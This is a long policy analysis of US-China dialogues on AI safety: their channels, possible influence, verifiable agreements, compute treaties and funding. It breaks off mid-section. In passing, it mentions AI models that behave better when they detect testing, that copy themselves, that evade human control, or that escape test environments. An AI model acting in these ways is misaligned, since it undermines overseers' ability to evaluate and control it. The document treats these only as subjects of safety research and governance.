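Kimmel, in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, reports that the Beijing research group Concordia AI counts 12 unofficial dialogues between China and the West. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, also gives a dozen since 2023, covering both Track 1.5 and Track 2. The count can include meetings with Europeans and meetings that officials attend in a private capacity, so it is broader than US-China Track 2 talks.

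The number 12 probably refers to series of talks rather than single meetings. The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, the International Dialogues on AI Safety and a dialogue on the digital economy alone have included a total of at least 13 meetings since October 2023.

Many of these dialogues may have little to do with catastrophic risk. Concordia earlier counted eight dialogues on AI since 2022, only two of which focused on the safety and governance of frontier models. At that rate, three of the current 12 would have that focus, although the share has probably grown as official interest in these risks has increased.

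### The main channels

| Channel | Convener | Participants | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, since 2019 | Brookings and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) | Former officials, experts on AI and security | Glossary of AI terms |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety, since 2023 | Safe AI Forum | Leading AI scientists | Joint statements |
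| Digital economy dialogue | National Committee on U.S.-China Relations and the China-U.S. Green Fund | Former officials, academics, business people | Recommendations to both governments |
| Joint research | Carnegie Endowment and Concordia AI | Policy researchers | Reports on AI safety |
| Visit to China, April 2026 | Institute for Security and Technology and two partners | Three Americans and their Chinese hosts | Presentations and private meetings |

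Private donors pay for much of this. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation have funded the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue. Yaqi Li's prize essay in China Focus, *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), lists both, along with Coefficient Giving, among the main funders of American participation in such work. The published accounts of the digital economy dialogue's 2025 round and of the April visit don't name a funder.

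**The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue** began after Brookings staff approached the chair of Tsinghua's CISS, a former vice foreign minister, at a forum in July 2019. The teams met that October and have since held meetings in third countries, or by video during the pandemic. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) count 14 rounds up to June 2026 in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*.

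By April 2024, the two teams had agreed that weapons using AI should comply with international law and operate under appropriate human oversight. They also agreed that a human must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, as Ryan Hass and Kahl wrote in Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. Members of both delegations have since written together about military AI in Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*.

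Their glossary gives separate American and Chinese definitions of each term. Suppose one country calls a weapon "autonomous" only if nobody can switch it off, while the other uses the word for any weapon that selects its own targets. If both promised not to build autonomous weapons, the first country could still build most of what the second thought it had banned. Negotiators who had both definitions in front of them would notice the problem before signing. Shanahan says the Thailand group was "talking past each other" about autonomous weapons until both sides put their definitions in writing.

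The work is slow. The teams discussed their first six terms in February 2024 and published the glossary that August. A year after that first discussion, they proposed 20 AI risk terms and each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). They added those nine to the glossary in March 2025 and one more term in January 2026, according to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024). This is still quick by diplomatic standards, since the five recognised nuclear powers took ten years to produce their joint glossary of nuclear terms.

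Li calls the glossary more precise than anything the US government has produced on AI terminology. That seems too generous, at least for the first six terms, because the teams compared definitions that government agencies in each country had already published. The glossary is useful mainly for showing how those definitions compare.

The dialogue has also shown that the two sides have different expectations about AGI. In 2025 Hass had the impression that his Chinese colleagues were more sceptical about when, or whether, anyone would build it. Dong Ting of CISS explained that many Chinese researchers see intelligence as building up endlessly through experience and prefer to work on practical applications. People with this view will probably find loss of control less urgent. The difference may be shrinking. According to Tsinghua CISS, by September 2026 its deputy director, Xiao Qian, saw a consensus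 on preparing for AGI emerging among Chinese developers.

The **International Dialogues on AI Safety** bring together scientists such as Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian winner of the Turing Award, and Andrew Yao. They have met in Britain, China and Italy. At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on five "red lines", which are things that no AI system should be able or allowed to do. One concerned systems that copy themselves without human approval, and another help with developing weapons. Guest and Williams, who had found few public warnings about catastrophic risk from the heads of Chinese AI companies, note that some company representatives signed too, which matters given how rare such warnings were. In Shanghai in July 2025, the scientists discussed AI systems that deceive people.

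The Safe AI Forum also holds smaller meetings. In March 2026 its researchers met scholars at Fudan University to compare how the two countries regulate frontier models.

The US-China digital economy dialogue mostly covers commercial issues such as chips, tariffs and wireless standards, but it now also covers AI safety. At the eighth round, in Beijing in October 2025, participants proposed that neither country launch cyberattacks on the other's AI data centres or critical infrastructure. They also wanted testing methods whose results both countries could use, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). Dennis Blair, a former US director of national intelligence, led the American delegation.

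The Carnegie Endowment works with Concordia AI on research, including a 2025 report on AI safety as a global public good that they wrote with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. In April 2026, Steven Kelly, chief trust officer of the Institute for Security and Technology and a former White House official, spent six days in Shanghai and Beijing with Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network and Karson Elmgren of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They spoke at two forums and met privately with officials and company staff. Kelly presented a method, borrowed from intelligence work, for spotting early signs that people are losing control of an AI system.

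The three planned to continue at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July. The annual event is convenient for such contacts because it attracts senior people from government, industry and universities. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) describes it as a hub for workshops and policy dialogues.

### The Singapore Consensus

A scientific exchange can be useful even if it doesn't persuade any officials. In April 2025 the Singapore government hosted a conference where researchers from China, the United States and elsewhere discussed which AI safety problems most need work. China Focus reports that 88 people from 11 countries signed the resulting paper, the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities. After a second conference in May 2026, more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to a new version.

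The 2026 steering committee included Bengio and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, as well as Yao and Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind contributed, as did staff from Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei.

The 2025 version grouped research into assessing a system's risks, building it safely and controlling it after release. The 2026 version adds "societal resilience", meaning preparation for failures that the other three don't prevent. Open-weight models show why it was needed. Before publishing such a model, a company can keep dangerous material out of its training data, a safeguard that is harder to remove than most others. It can also retrain a copy to do harm, to learn what a criminal might achieve with the model. If both measures fail, screening orders for synthetic DNA could still stop someone from making a pathogen.

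A safety researcher at Alibaba or Anthropic could try the retraining test without waiting for the US and Chinese governments to reach an agreement. Companies also have less reason to hide such a method than to hide how they made their models more capable. The contributors argue that research on managing AI risks is often in everyone's interest, at least where it doesn't involve sensitive intellectual property.

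But no company has to use the research. The contributors agreed on priorities without any commitment from their employers. They acknowledge that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. Better research alone can't provide those incentives.

A larger group, also led by Bengio, wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which assesses the evidence on AI risks. Its contributors include Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI and Scott Singer of Carnegie. According to AI Safety in China, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading Chinese foreign-policy think tank, cited this series of reports in May 2026 when it argued that managing AI's risks had become a global issue. The citation is a small but traceable sign of influence, which private conversations rarely produce.

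### Whether private talks prepared the Geneva meeting

In *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write that the Brookings-Tsinghua talks helped prepare the ground for the governments' Geneva meeting in May 2024. An article in China-US Focus makes a similar claim about unofficial talks in general, citing the Brookings dialogue as an example.

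MacCarthy and Schonander offer no evidence for the link. They also say the Geneva meeting focused on military uses of AI, which would match the Brookings agenda closely. But Sun Chenghao, in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, says the officials discussed the risks of AI technology, global governance and other shared concerns.

The best support comes from a participant in the Thailand talks, who spoke anonymously to DefenseScoop. In November 2023, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in San Francisco to hold official talks on AI. The participant thought they probably wouldn't have done so without Track 2 dialogues, because officials had to feel comfortable with a complicated subject before recommending it to their leaders. This is plausible, and former officials would have been well placed to reassure their old colleagues. But the participant had spent years on such dialogues and didn't identify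 any official they had persuaded.

Both governments also had other reasons to talk. They had signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety at a summit in Britain two weeks before the San Francisco meeting (Siddiqui et al., 2025). ChatGPT's release a year earlier had drawn political attention to AI worldwide. The presidents could have reached the same decision without the dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua.

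The Geneva meeting was poorly prepared. Hass, who has taken part in the Brookings dialogue for seven years, calls it "shambolic" in Brookings' podcast and says the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda. The private talks might therefore have helped persuade the presidents that their officials should meet, but done little to prepare those officials. According to Geopolitechs, diplomats led the Chinese delegation instead of the agencies that usually negotiate on AI governance. Even if Tsinghua's experts had briefed those agencies well, the briefing might not have reached the diplomats.

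### The nuclear statement and other possible effects

The case for influence is somewhat stronger with the November 2024 statement in which Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had publicly reported agreement on almost the same principle seven months earlier. Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation helps fund the dialogue, suggested that the presidents' agreement "came from the publication of a common glossary".

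The glossary probably did not lead the presidents to endorse the principle. It came out less than three months before they met, and none of the first six terms the teams discussed was specifically about nuclear command. Officials from both countries also had their own working group on nuclear command that year and may have reached the same wording without help. Kahl was more careful and said only that he was proud the presidents had endorsed the principle. The dialogue did at least identify something both governments would accept.

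Such questions may be impossible to settle. Governments can use ideas from Track 2 because they don't have to say where the ideas came from, but this also prevents outsiders from tracing them. The lack of proof is therefore only weak evidence that the talks failed. Hass adds that several meetings can seem to achieve nothing before one achieves a lot. He may be right, but an organiser could use the same argument to defend a dialogue that never achieves anything.

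Contact with foreign scientists may have had more effect inside China. Singer and colleagues trace the China AI Safety and Development Association to a few Chinese scientists who began to worry about AI safety in the late 2010s. Senior figures from China's AI community then took part in international forums such as the 2023 summit in Britain. These contacts probably gave them ideas and some standing at home, but the association also served the government's aims.

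In October 2025, participants in the digital economy dialogue urged the two governments to begin talks on AI safety, and by September 2026 the governments had done so. The participants also wanted leading laboratories and safety experts to run a separate dialogue on loss of control that was "not subject to bilateral pressures". The governments instead placed their AI dialogue inside the trade negotiations, where such pressures are hard to avoid.

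The three Americans who visited in April were still in China when the *Wall Street Journal* reported that AI would be on the agenda for the May summit, so they can't have put it there by reporting back. The aim that Bessent announced after the summit also left out their main subject and concerned only criminals and terrorists.

Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) helps explain the gap. It finds that proposals about loss of control are unlikely to make much progress with Chinese regulators, who still focus mainly on content and information security. By September the official agenda had widened to include uncontrolled AI agents, but the attack on Hugging Face probably did more to cause this than years of private talks. The talks may still have helped officials understand the attack.

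### A small circle

The same people appear in many of these exchanges. Xiao Qian has taken part in the Brookings dialogue since it began and joined the digital economy delegation in 2025. Yao took part in the International Dialogues and the Singapore Consensus, and is a leading figure in the Chinese safety association. Meserole went from Brookings to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and now sits on the Singapore steering committee. Fynn Heide co-founded the Safe AI Forum and co-wrote *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a guide for people who organise such meetings.

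People speak more openly to someone they have known for years. Meserole thinks dinners and side conversations were important in building trust, and that the dialogue got through the pandemic partly because its members had already met in person. But when the same experts agree in Munich, Shanghai and Singapore, that is weaker evidence of a wide consensus than if three separate groups had agreed. A dozen dialogues may also provide far fewer than a dozen independent routes to policymakers, because their members overlap.

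According to Li, American researchers who join Track 2 talks on safety have little contact with the think tanks that advise Congress on competing with China. There is also no channel for bringing the glossary's definitions into the work of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US agency that writes technical standards. Li suggests appointing people to pass such results to the standards bodies in both countries.

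Chinese experts often have closer links to their government. The association they founded includes bodies with direct government ties, such as the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, whose staff also contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus. But Americans can't easily tell which officials a Chinese expert influences. Matt Sheehan, a Carnegie researcher who has mapped the Chinese agencies that deal with AI, says in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* that parts of his map are informed speculation, because outsiders see little of how the agencies compete.

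### Speaking freely

When a Tsinghua professor with close ties to the state rejects a proposal, an American can't be sure whether the professor dislikes it or is repeating an official position. Li says this doubt limits which joint projects Western researchers will take on. A scripted answer still has some value because it shows what Beijing wants Americans to hear, but it can't reveal what a Chinese expert privately fears.

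War games can help with this. Schneider says that even simple scenarios draw people away from their scripts, perhaps because it is easier to criticise a fictional country's missile than their own army's. But unscripted talk also has risks. DefenseScoop reported that in one discussion of acceptable error rates, a Chinese participant proposed a 75% safety level and suggested that the result might be "One dead American". The former US official who told the story thought the participant might have been joking.

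### Visas and secrets

Some experts can't get to the meetings. At the 2025 digital economy dialogue, participants asked the United States to make it easier for Chinese researchers in AI and semiconductors to get conference visas, and to stop unjustified refusals. Meeting in a third country, in Munich or Singapore for example, avoids the need for an American or Chinese visa, but it doesn't remove the political pressure. Xiao Qian says each increase in sanctions made the Brookings dialogue harder to hold.

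Governments also have reason to worry about what their citizens say in these meetings. Guest and Williams describe two kinds of leak. First, an American scientist who explains how to make a model obey instructions may also help China build a better military system, since obedience makes a model more useful for any purpose. Second, a participant may reveal how advanced a country's AI is without explaining how to build it. For example, a country that learned its rival's AI was very good at defending computer networks could invest in more sophisticated attacks.

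A leak of the second kind could make a race more or less dangerous. Guest and Williams cite a model, newer than the one by Armstrong and colleagues, in which more openness about capabilities adds to the danger only if a small lead makes a large difference to who wins. They therefore treat national security as a firmer reason for secrecy than the fear of speeding up the race.

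## What the two countries could agree on and check

Proposals for US-China cooperation on AI range from swapping test methods to a joint halt on training more capable models. Swapping test methods would reveal very little, but a halt would require each government to let the other inspect its data centres, because neither would take the other's word.

| Proposal | What each side reveals or gives up | What it could prevent | How cheating would show |
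|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange of safety practices | Some test methods and safeguards | Accidents the other side knows how to avoid | Methods that fail when the other side tries them |
| Regulation in parallel | How its rules and tests work | A race based on mistaken fears | Rules that regulators don't enforce |
| Joint work against misuse | Some knowledge of threats and software flaws | Attacks by terrorists and criminals | An attack through a flaw that one government had kept secret |
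| Declared computing capacity | The number and location of its AI chips | Large secret projects | Chips in sales records but not in the declaration |
| Verified pause | Further progress, and access to its data centres | Models too capable to control | Unexplained computing, or a whistleblower |

### Exchanging safety practices

*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes that technical experts from both governments meet regularly, without negotiating. The experts would describe how they test models before release and keep them under control. The talks would start with cyberattacks, with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and with errors such as defective code that could damage critical infrastructure.

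Suppose a Chinese laboratory discovers that one of its models behaves better when it can tell it is being tested. The laboratory could explain how it noticed, and American testers could look for the same behaviour in their own models. Neither country would have to hand over a model or promise anything. If the method didn't work, the Americans would find out when they tried it. A claim such as "we tested our model and found nothing" is much harder to check, because checking it would require access to the model.

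A country could also listen and contribute nothing. The other side would probably notice after a few meetings and could stop sharing.

Others want more from the talks. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, hopes for agreements that would constrain China's AI development and, modestly, America's. Paul Triolo, the technology consultant, suggests red lines on subjects such as AI-enabled cyberattacks and the theft of models. MacCarthy and Schonander think red lines might come later, once the two sides trust each other a little. Their precedent is the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, in which neither country's restraint depended on the other's. That independence makes an exchange easy to start, but it also means the exchange can't stop a government from doing what it wants.

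### Regulating in parallel

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) proposes what he calls "AI safety in parallel". Each country would regulate its own developers because it sees dangerous AI as a threat to itself, whatever the other country does. Meanwhile, officials and private experts from both countries would share what they learn. A binding agreement would help, but the approach doesn't depend on one.

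American researchers have more experience testing whether a model can discover new pathogens or evade human control, while China has more experience regulating AI. Experts from industry, universities and government write the technical standards for China's system of registering and testing models. Regulators have since used the same tools to require labels on AI-generated content and set rules for companion chatbots. Sheehan thinks the United States could learn from how the system works, though he doesn't want it to copy China's controls on speech.

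Like Founders Pledge, Sheehan expects contact to calm the race by correcting mistaken fears. If a Chinese official says that developers test whether models can copy themselves, an American can ask how the test works, which models failed and what their developers did next. An official without a real testing programme to describe will struggle to answer. Good answers don't prove that China will act on the results, but Sheehan thinks they help Americans predict what it might do.

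Better information won't help much if the two countries already understand each other and still prefer to cut precautions. Sheehan accepts that his approach may not be enough.

Without an agreement, the nearest thing to cheating would be strict rules that regulators don't enforce. Sheehan also warns against treating safety as a bargaining chip. If Chinese officials offer more safety work only in return for looser export controls, he thinks the Americans should walk away, because a government that regulates AI as a favour to another is unlikely to do it well.

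### Whether safety methods also pass on capability

A test for a dangerous ability can help a developer train a model to have that ability. For example, a test might score a model's answers to problems in growing a virus. A developer who has the questions and scoring rules can train a model by rewarding it for high scores. The developer would learn much less from knowing only that American laboratories test whether models can help with growing viruses.

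Sheehan proposes sharing methods that improve safety far more than capability. If a technique made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, he would probably want even an adversary to use it. If a subject seemed too risky, the two sides could discuss their general approach to testing and leave out the details. But nobody can measure safety in percentages, so someone has to judge each method separately.

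Methods for containing a model, such as closing the gaps that let agents escape a test environment, probably pass on the least capability, because they limit what a model can do. Methods that make a model follow instructions are harder to judge, because an obedient model is also more useful to an army, as Guest and Williams point out.

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) cites a precedent from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to prevent unintended nuclear detonations. But safety is often harder to separate from performance in AI than in nuclear weapons, where a lock that prevents an accidental explosion doesn't make the bomb more powerful.

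### Common ground on paper

To find topics on which the two countries already agree, Siddiqui and colleagues collected 44 documents in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including regulations, technical standards, company white papers and reports on new models. Researchers fluent in both languages read them line by line and labelled 430 relevant passages by the risk each described or the remedy it proposed. Two of the researchers then separately judged how far the countries agreed on each topic and settled their differences by discussion.

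| Overlap | Risks | Ways to govern AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users, unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety, consulting outside groups |
| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities, weak cybersecurity, bias, decisions nobody can explain, failure in unusual conditions | Model evaluations, adversarial testing, outside audits, licensing or registration, watermarks |
| Weak | Privacy | Limits on data or computing power, risk assessments, disclosure, liability, pilot schemes |

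The two countries agree most strongly on risks related to ordinary product quality. They overlap only moderately on dangerous capabilities, the topic closest to catastrophic risk, because they assess them differently. A Chinese state-linked research academy tested models on hazardous chemicals, but classed the topic as "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. American policy focused on how much a model adds to what a would-be attacker could already find on the internet. A model that refuses to name a poison would do well on the Chinese test, but it might still help an attacker who breaks the work into innocent-looking questions.

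The weak overlap on limits to computing power is a bad sign for the more ambitious proposals, which depend on such limits.

These findings are dated. Much of the American evidence came from President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked. A 2024 draft of a Chinese safety standard mentioned AI-made chemical and biological weapons, but a later draft dropped the reference. TC260, the committee behind that standard, has since discussed weapons of mass destruction in its safety framework, so the overlap may now be larger. The researchers also didn't calculate how often two readers would label the same passage the same way.

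In January 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published recommendations that match each topic to a forum. Governments would discuss tests for dangerous capabilities and ways to keep models from terrorists and criminals. Standards bodies would address reliability, and industry groups would bring Chinese companies into their work on marking AI-generated content. Private dialogues would try out newer ideas, such as registering models that use more than a set amount of computing power.

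### Kimmel's poll

Before the September 2026 summit, Kimmel asked 13 people to rate 12 topics for a government dialogue on AI safety. Some of the topics came from the Siddiqui study. Seven of the raters were former US officials who had taken part in official talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. The other six worked on AI safety or in unofficial dialogues about it. Each person scored every topic from 1 to 5 on feasibility, meaning the chance that government talks would make meaningful progress, and on value in reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

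When Kimmel combined the two scores, four topics led:

- models that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on models
- risks specific to non-state actors
- renewed talks on nuclear risk

Kimmel thinks the first three did well because experts can discuss them in technical terms and the two governments mostly want the same thing.

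Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, but they disagreed about whether it could work. The former officials rated only two topics above 50% for feasibility, which presumably means above the midpoint of the 1-to-5 scale. These were nuclear risk and the use of new AI models to repair flaws in open-source software. The AI safety group was more hopeful about nearly every topic and considered the topics more urgent.

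Nuclear risk is the only topic on both lists. None of the other three leading topics got above 50% among people who had negotiated with China. Those three rank highly because of their value, the AI safety group's optimism, or both.

The exact ranking means little with so few participants. One former official changing a score from 2 to 4 would have raised the group's average by almost 0.3, which could easily reorder two topics with similar scores. Kimmel also chose participants from personal contacts and referrals, so another diplomat's contacts might have answered differently. The gap in optimism is somewhat more reliable because it appeared on nearly every topic. But the same 13 people rated all twelve topics, so two or three habitual optimists could have produced much of the gap.

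None of the former officials was Chinese, so the poll can't show what Beijing would find feasible. It is best read as advice from a small group with unusual experience of how such talks fail, though most of that experience dates from before AI agents were breaking into companies.

### Misuse by third parties

Most of the topics that ranked highest in the poll concern people both governments want to stop. The two sides could warn each other about groups trying to use AI for an attack, compare tests for biological risks, and agree on how to protect model weights from theft. Siddiqui and colleagues, who found that documents from both countries stress the theft of weights, suggest a separate subgroup on criminals and other non-state actors with strong hacking skills.

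This shared interest has limits, because American companies also want to protect their weights from the Chinese state. Detailed advice on how to keep out a criminal gang would also help Chinese companies keep out American spies, and could show Chinese spies which defences to expect. The two governments could safely exchange general standards, but probably not the layout of a particular company's network.

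Repairing open-source software is more promising because both countries use much of the same code. Someone uses an AI model to find a flaw and tells the volunteers or company that maintain the code, and everyone installs the repair. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found previously unknown flaws, and set up a project to help other organisations fix their systems. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the project grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and Dario Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. In July the US government still limited the more capable version, Mythos 5, to approved American users.

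Joint work doesn't require China to have the model. An American company could run it on shared code and report the flaws to the maintainers, who would publish a repair for everybody. The bigger obstacle is that intelligence agencies use such flaws to break into foreign computers, and they can't use a flaw once it is repaired. If one government kept a flaw secret, the other might learn of it only after an attack, and would then have to prove that the first government had known about it.

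MacCarthy and Schonander also suggest joint research on securing open-weight models, which they consider an unsolved technical problem. They advise the United States not to press China to restrict such models. China would see the pressure as an attempt to hold it back, and the US government itself encourages American companies to release open-weight models.

### What inspectors can count

An agreement to limit AI needs something that inspectors can count. They can count the chips used to train models, but not the models themselves, because a model is a file that anyone with access can copy.

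Only a few companies, such as Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China, design advanced AI chips, and only a few factories make them. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a United Nations brief by scientific advisers, explains that computing power can be measured, for example in operations per second, and that few companies own large amounts of it. Large data centres also use enough electricity to be hard to hide. The brief adds that it is possible, now or soon, to check where chips are and how much of their work is training new models rather than running finished ones for users (inference).

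Algorithms are much harder to check. A better training method lets the same chips produce a more capable model, and inspectors can't detect the change from the building or its electricity use. The purpose of a training run is also hard to check. A model for designing medicines and a general model that could also design weapons may use the same chips for the same number of weeks. A developer can also split one run across several data centres so that no single centre appears to be doing a large run.

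*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, describes two further problems, though it concludes that verification may still be workable. The first is a trade-off between transparency and security. To prove that a run was harmless, a company might have to show inspectors its code and data, which are the secrets it most wants to keep from the inspectors' country. The second is that inspectors cannot prove a country has no hidden data centres, however many inspections find nothing.

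Random checks could help inspectors verify how declared data centres are used. Suppose an operator keeps a log of its computing tasks and says that they all served customers. Inspectors could pick tasks at random, repeat them on a computer that both sides trust, and compare the results. If 1% of the entries were false, 300 checks would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). The same task can give slightly different results each time, so inspectors would need to distinguish normal variation from false entries. Random checks also can't detect work that the operator left out of the log.

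### Declaring computing capacity

As a first step, each government could declare how many AI chips it has and where they are. This would make a large secret project harder to run, though it wouldn't limit anything. Inspectors could compare the declaration with manufacturers' sales records. If the records showed 100,000 chips going to an operator that had declared 80,000, the operator would have to account for the other 20,000.

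Chips could also report their location. A trusted computer sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes ten milliseconds, the chip must be within about 1,000 kilometres of the computer. If the owner extracted the key, another machine could send the reply instead.

To make an honest declaration, Beijing would have to list the chips smuggled into China in breach of American law and tell the United States where they are. It would probably want a promise that Washington wouldn't use the list to tighten export controls. Both countries' armed forces might also object to giving a rival a map of facilities that it could attack in a war.

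### A verified pause

In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that believes superintelligence could cause human extinction, published a draft treaty for a long halt. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. It would set limits on the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model:

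- **Below 10²²:** anyone may train the model without asking.
- **From 10²² to 10²⁴:** the developer needs approval, and inspectors monitor the training.
- **Above 10²⁴:** the treaty bans the training.

The ban would start below the current frontier. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another with that much computation.

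The treaty would also ban groups of more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored buildings. The limit is so low because larger groups could reach 10²⁴ operations quickly. In a rough calculation that assumes each chip performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 chips would need about four years, while a hidden group of 10,000 would need less than three days. Inspectors would therefore have to find existing chips as well as track new ones, using sales records, electricity use, intelligence agencies and surprise inspections.

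Limits on chips would slowly stop working if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in just over four years, and developers could train it without telling anyone. The treaty therefore also bans research that makes general AI more capable. Governments would enforce the ban through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Scher and colleagues consider this practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. This seems the weakest part of the plan, since a researcher can work out an idea on paper and keep it secret for years.

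Countries that broke the rules would face sanctions and, if these failed, action to disrupt their projects. Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty would require the US to give up its lead, could expose sensitive information and currently has no political support.

Another plan came out in July 2026. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030, recommends a course of action that its authors call Plan A. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the United States and China would:

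1. take joint control of the supply of new AI chips
2. establish where all existing chips are
3. move the chips to data centres that each other's auditors can inspect.

Training would then continue under a shared limit on capability, which both countries would raise at the same pace. In the mid-2030s they would pause once AI was about as capable as the best human experts, and use it to work out how to make more powerful systems safe. The blog's author wrote some of Plan A and has recommended grants to develop the monitoring technology, so this account is sympathetic.

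The plan assumes that both sides will try to cheat. It expects 98.5% of existing chips to be traced, and calculates that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project behind the plan, said in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that countries could declare. The first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre.

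A lot depends on that decade. If a country had a million H100s, 1.5% of them would be 15,000 chips, which could exceed the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in under two days. The limit is deliberately cautious, so exceeding it once might not be dangerous, but the two groups differ on how much hidden computing power the world could tolerate. *Additional research for Plan A* says that members of the team disagreed about covert projects and "continue to have substantial uncertainty".

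The two proposals also take opposite approaches to research. Plan A would have companies publish almost everything about how they train models, so that outsiders can spot unsafe methods and no company gets far ahead. Scher and colleagues want to stop the research altogether, partly because a secret project could use any published improvement.

Under either plan, China would give up much of its secrecy and the United States would give up its lead. Astral Codex Ten expects China to accept because it would prefer an enforced tie to losing. By the same reasoning, American leaders would be harder to persuade, unless they come to fear their own companies' models more than China's.

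A deal could also collapse. Astral Codex Ten points out that the nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years, though the START treaties between the United States and Russia held for decades. If an AI agreement failed after several years, both countries would have many more chips than before and could race even faster. Kokotajlo therefore wants any data centres built after the deal to be destroyed if it breaks down. This would be very hard to arrange, because a country leaving the agreement would have a strong incentive to protect its data centres.

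The authors don't expect Plan A to happen. They put the chance of it, or something like it, at 5% to 20%, according to Rodriguez and Cox. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, cites individual estimates of 3% to 15%, and a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously weakened within ten years. If the chance of adoption is 10%, the chance of adopting an agreement that lasts a decade without being seriously weakened is about 5%. Friedman objects that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs.

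This is a fair criticism of Plan A as a forecast, but parts of the plan could be useful sooner. Scher and colleagues describe a version of their treaty that begins with transparency and confidence-building. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, which is close to Sheehan's approach. The monitoring equipment would take another one to two years to develop, according to Astral Codex Ten. Engineers can start on it without China's agreement. If they wait until the two governments want a deal, the governments will have no way to check compliance.

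## How much money goes to this work and what it buys

Monitoring equipment for a US-China agreement on AI could cost billions of dollars, an amount only governments could pay. Donors can afford the work that comes before an agreement, such as dialogues, research on Chinese AI policy and prototypes of monitoring devices. Public records show about $1.8 million in grants for such work in 2025, equal to roughly 0.4% of the approximately $440 million that three of the main AI safety funders directed that year. The true share is higher because many grants are private or support an organisation's whole budget.

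### Which grants count

The large funders don't report US-China work separately. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives one combined figure for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations). *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), which covers the Survival and Flourishing Fund, separates AI from biosecurity but doesn't divide AI further. Any estimate of spending on US-China work therefore has to start from individual grants.

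Grants for dialogues, expertise on China, safety work inside China and research on verification clearly belong in the count. The count excludes talks on subjects other than AI, such as the US-China talks on strategic nuclear weapons that Founders Pledge helped the Pacific Forum restart.

Research on export controls is harder to classify. In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave the Center for AI Safety $300,000 for analysis relevant to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs the controls. Founders Pledge credits the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab with the first public evidence of how leading Chinese laboratories evade the controls. Better knowledge of where chips go could one day help inspectors verify an agreement. But its immediate use is to enforce rules that Beijing opposes, so counting this research as work on better relations would be misleading.

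### The grants on record

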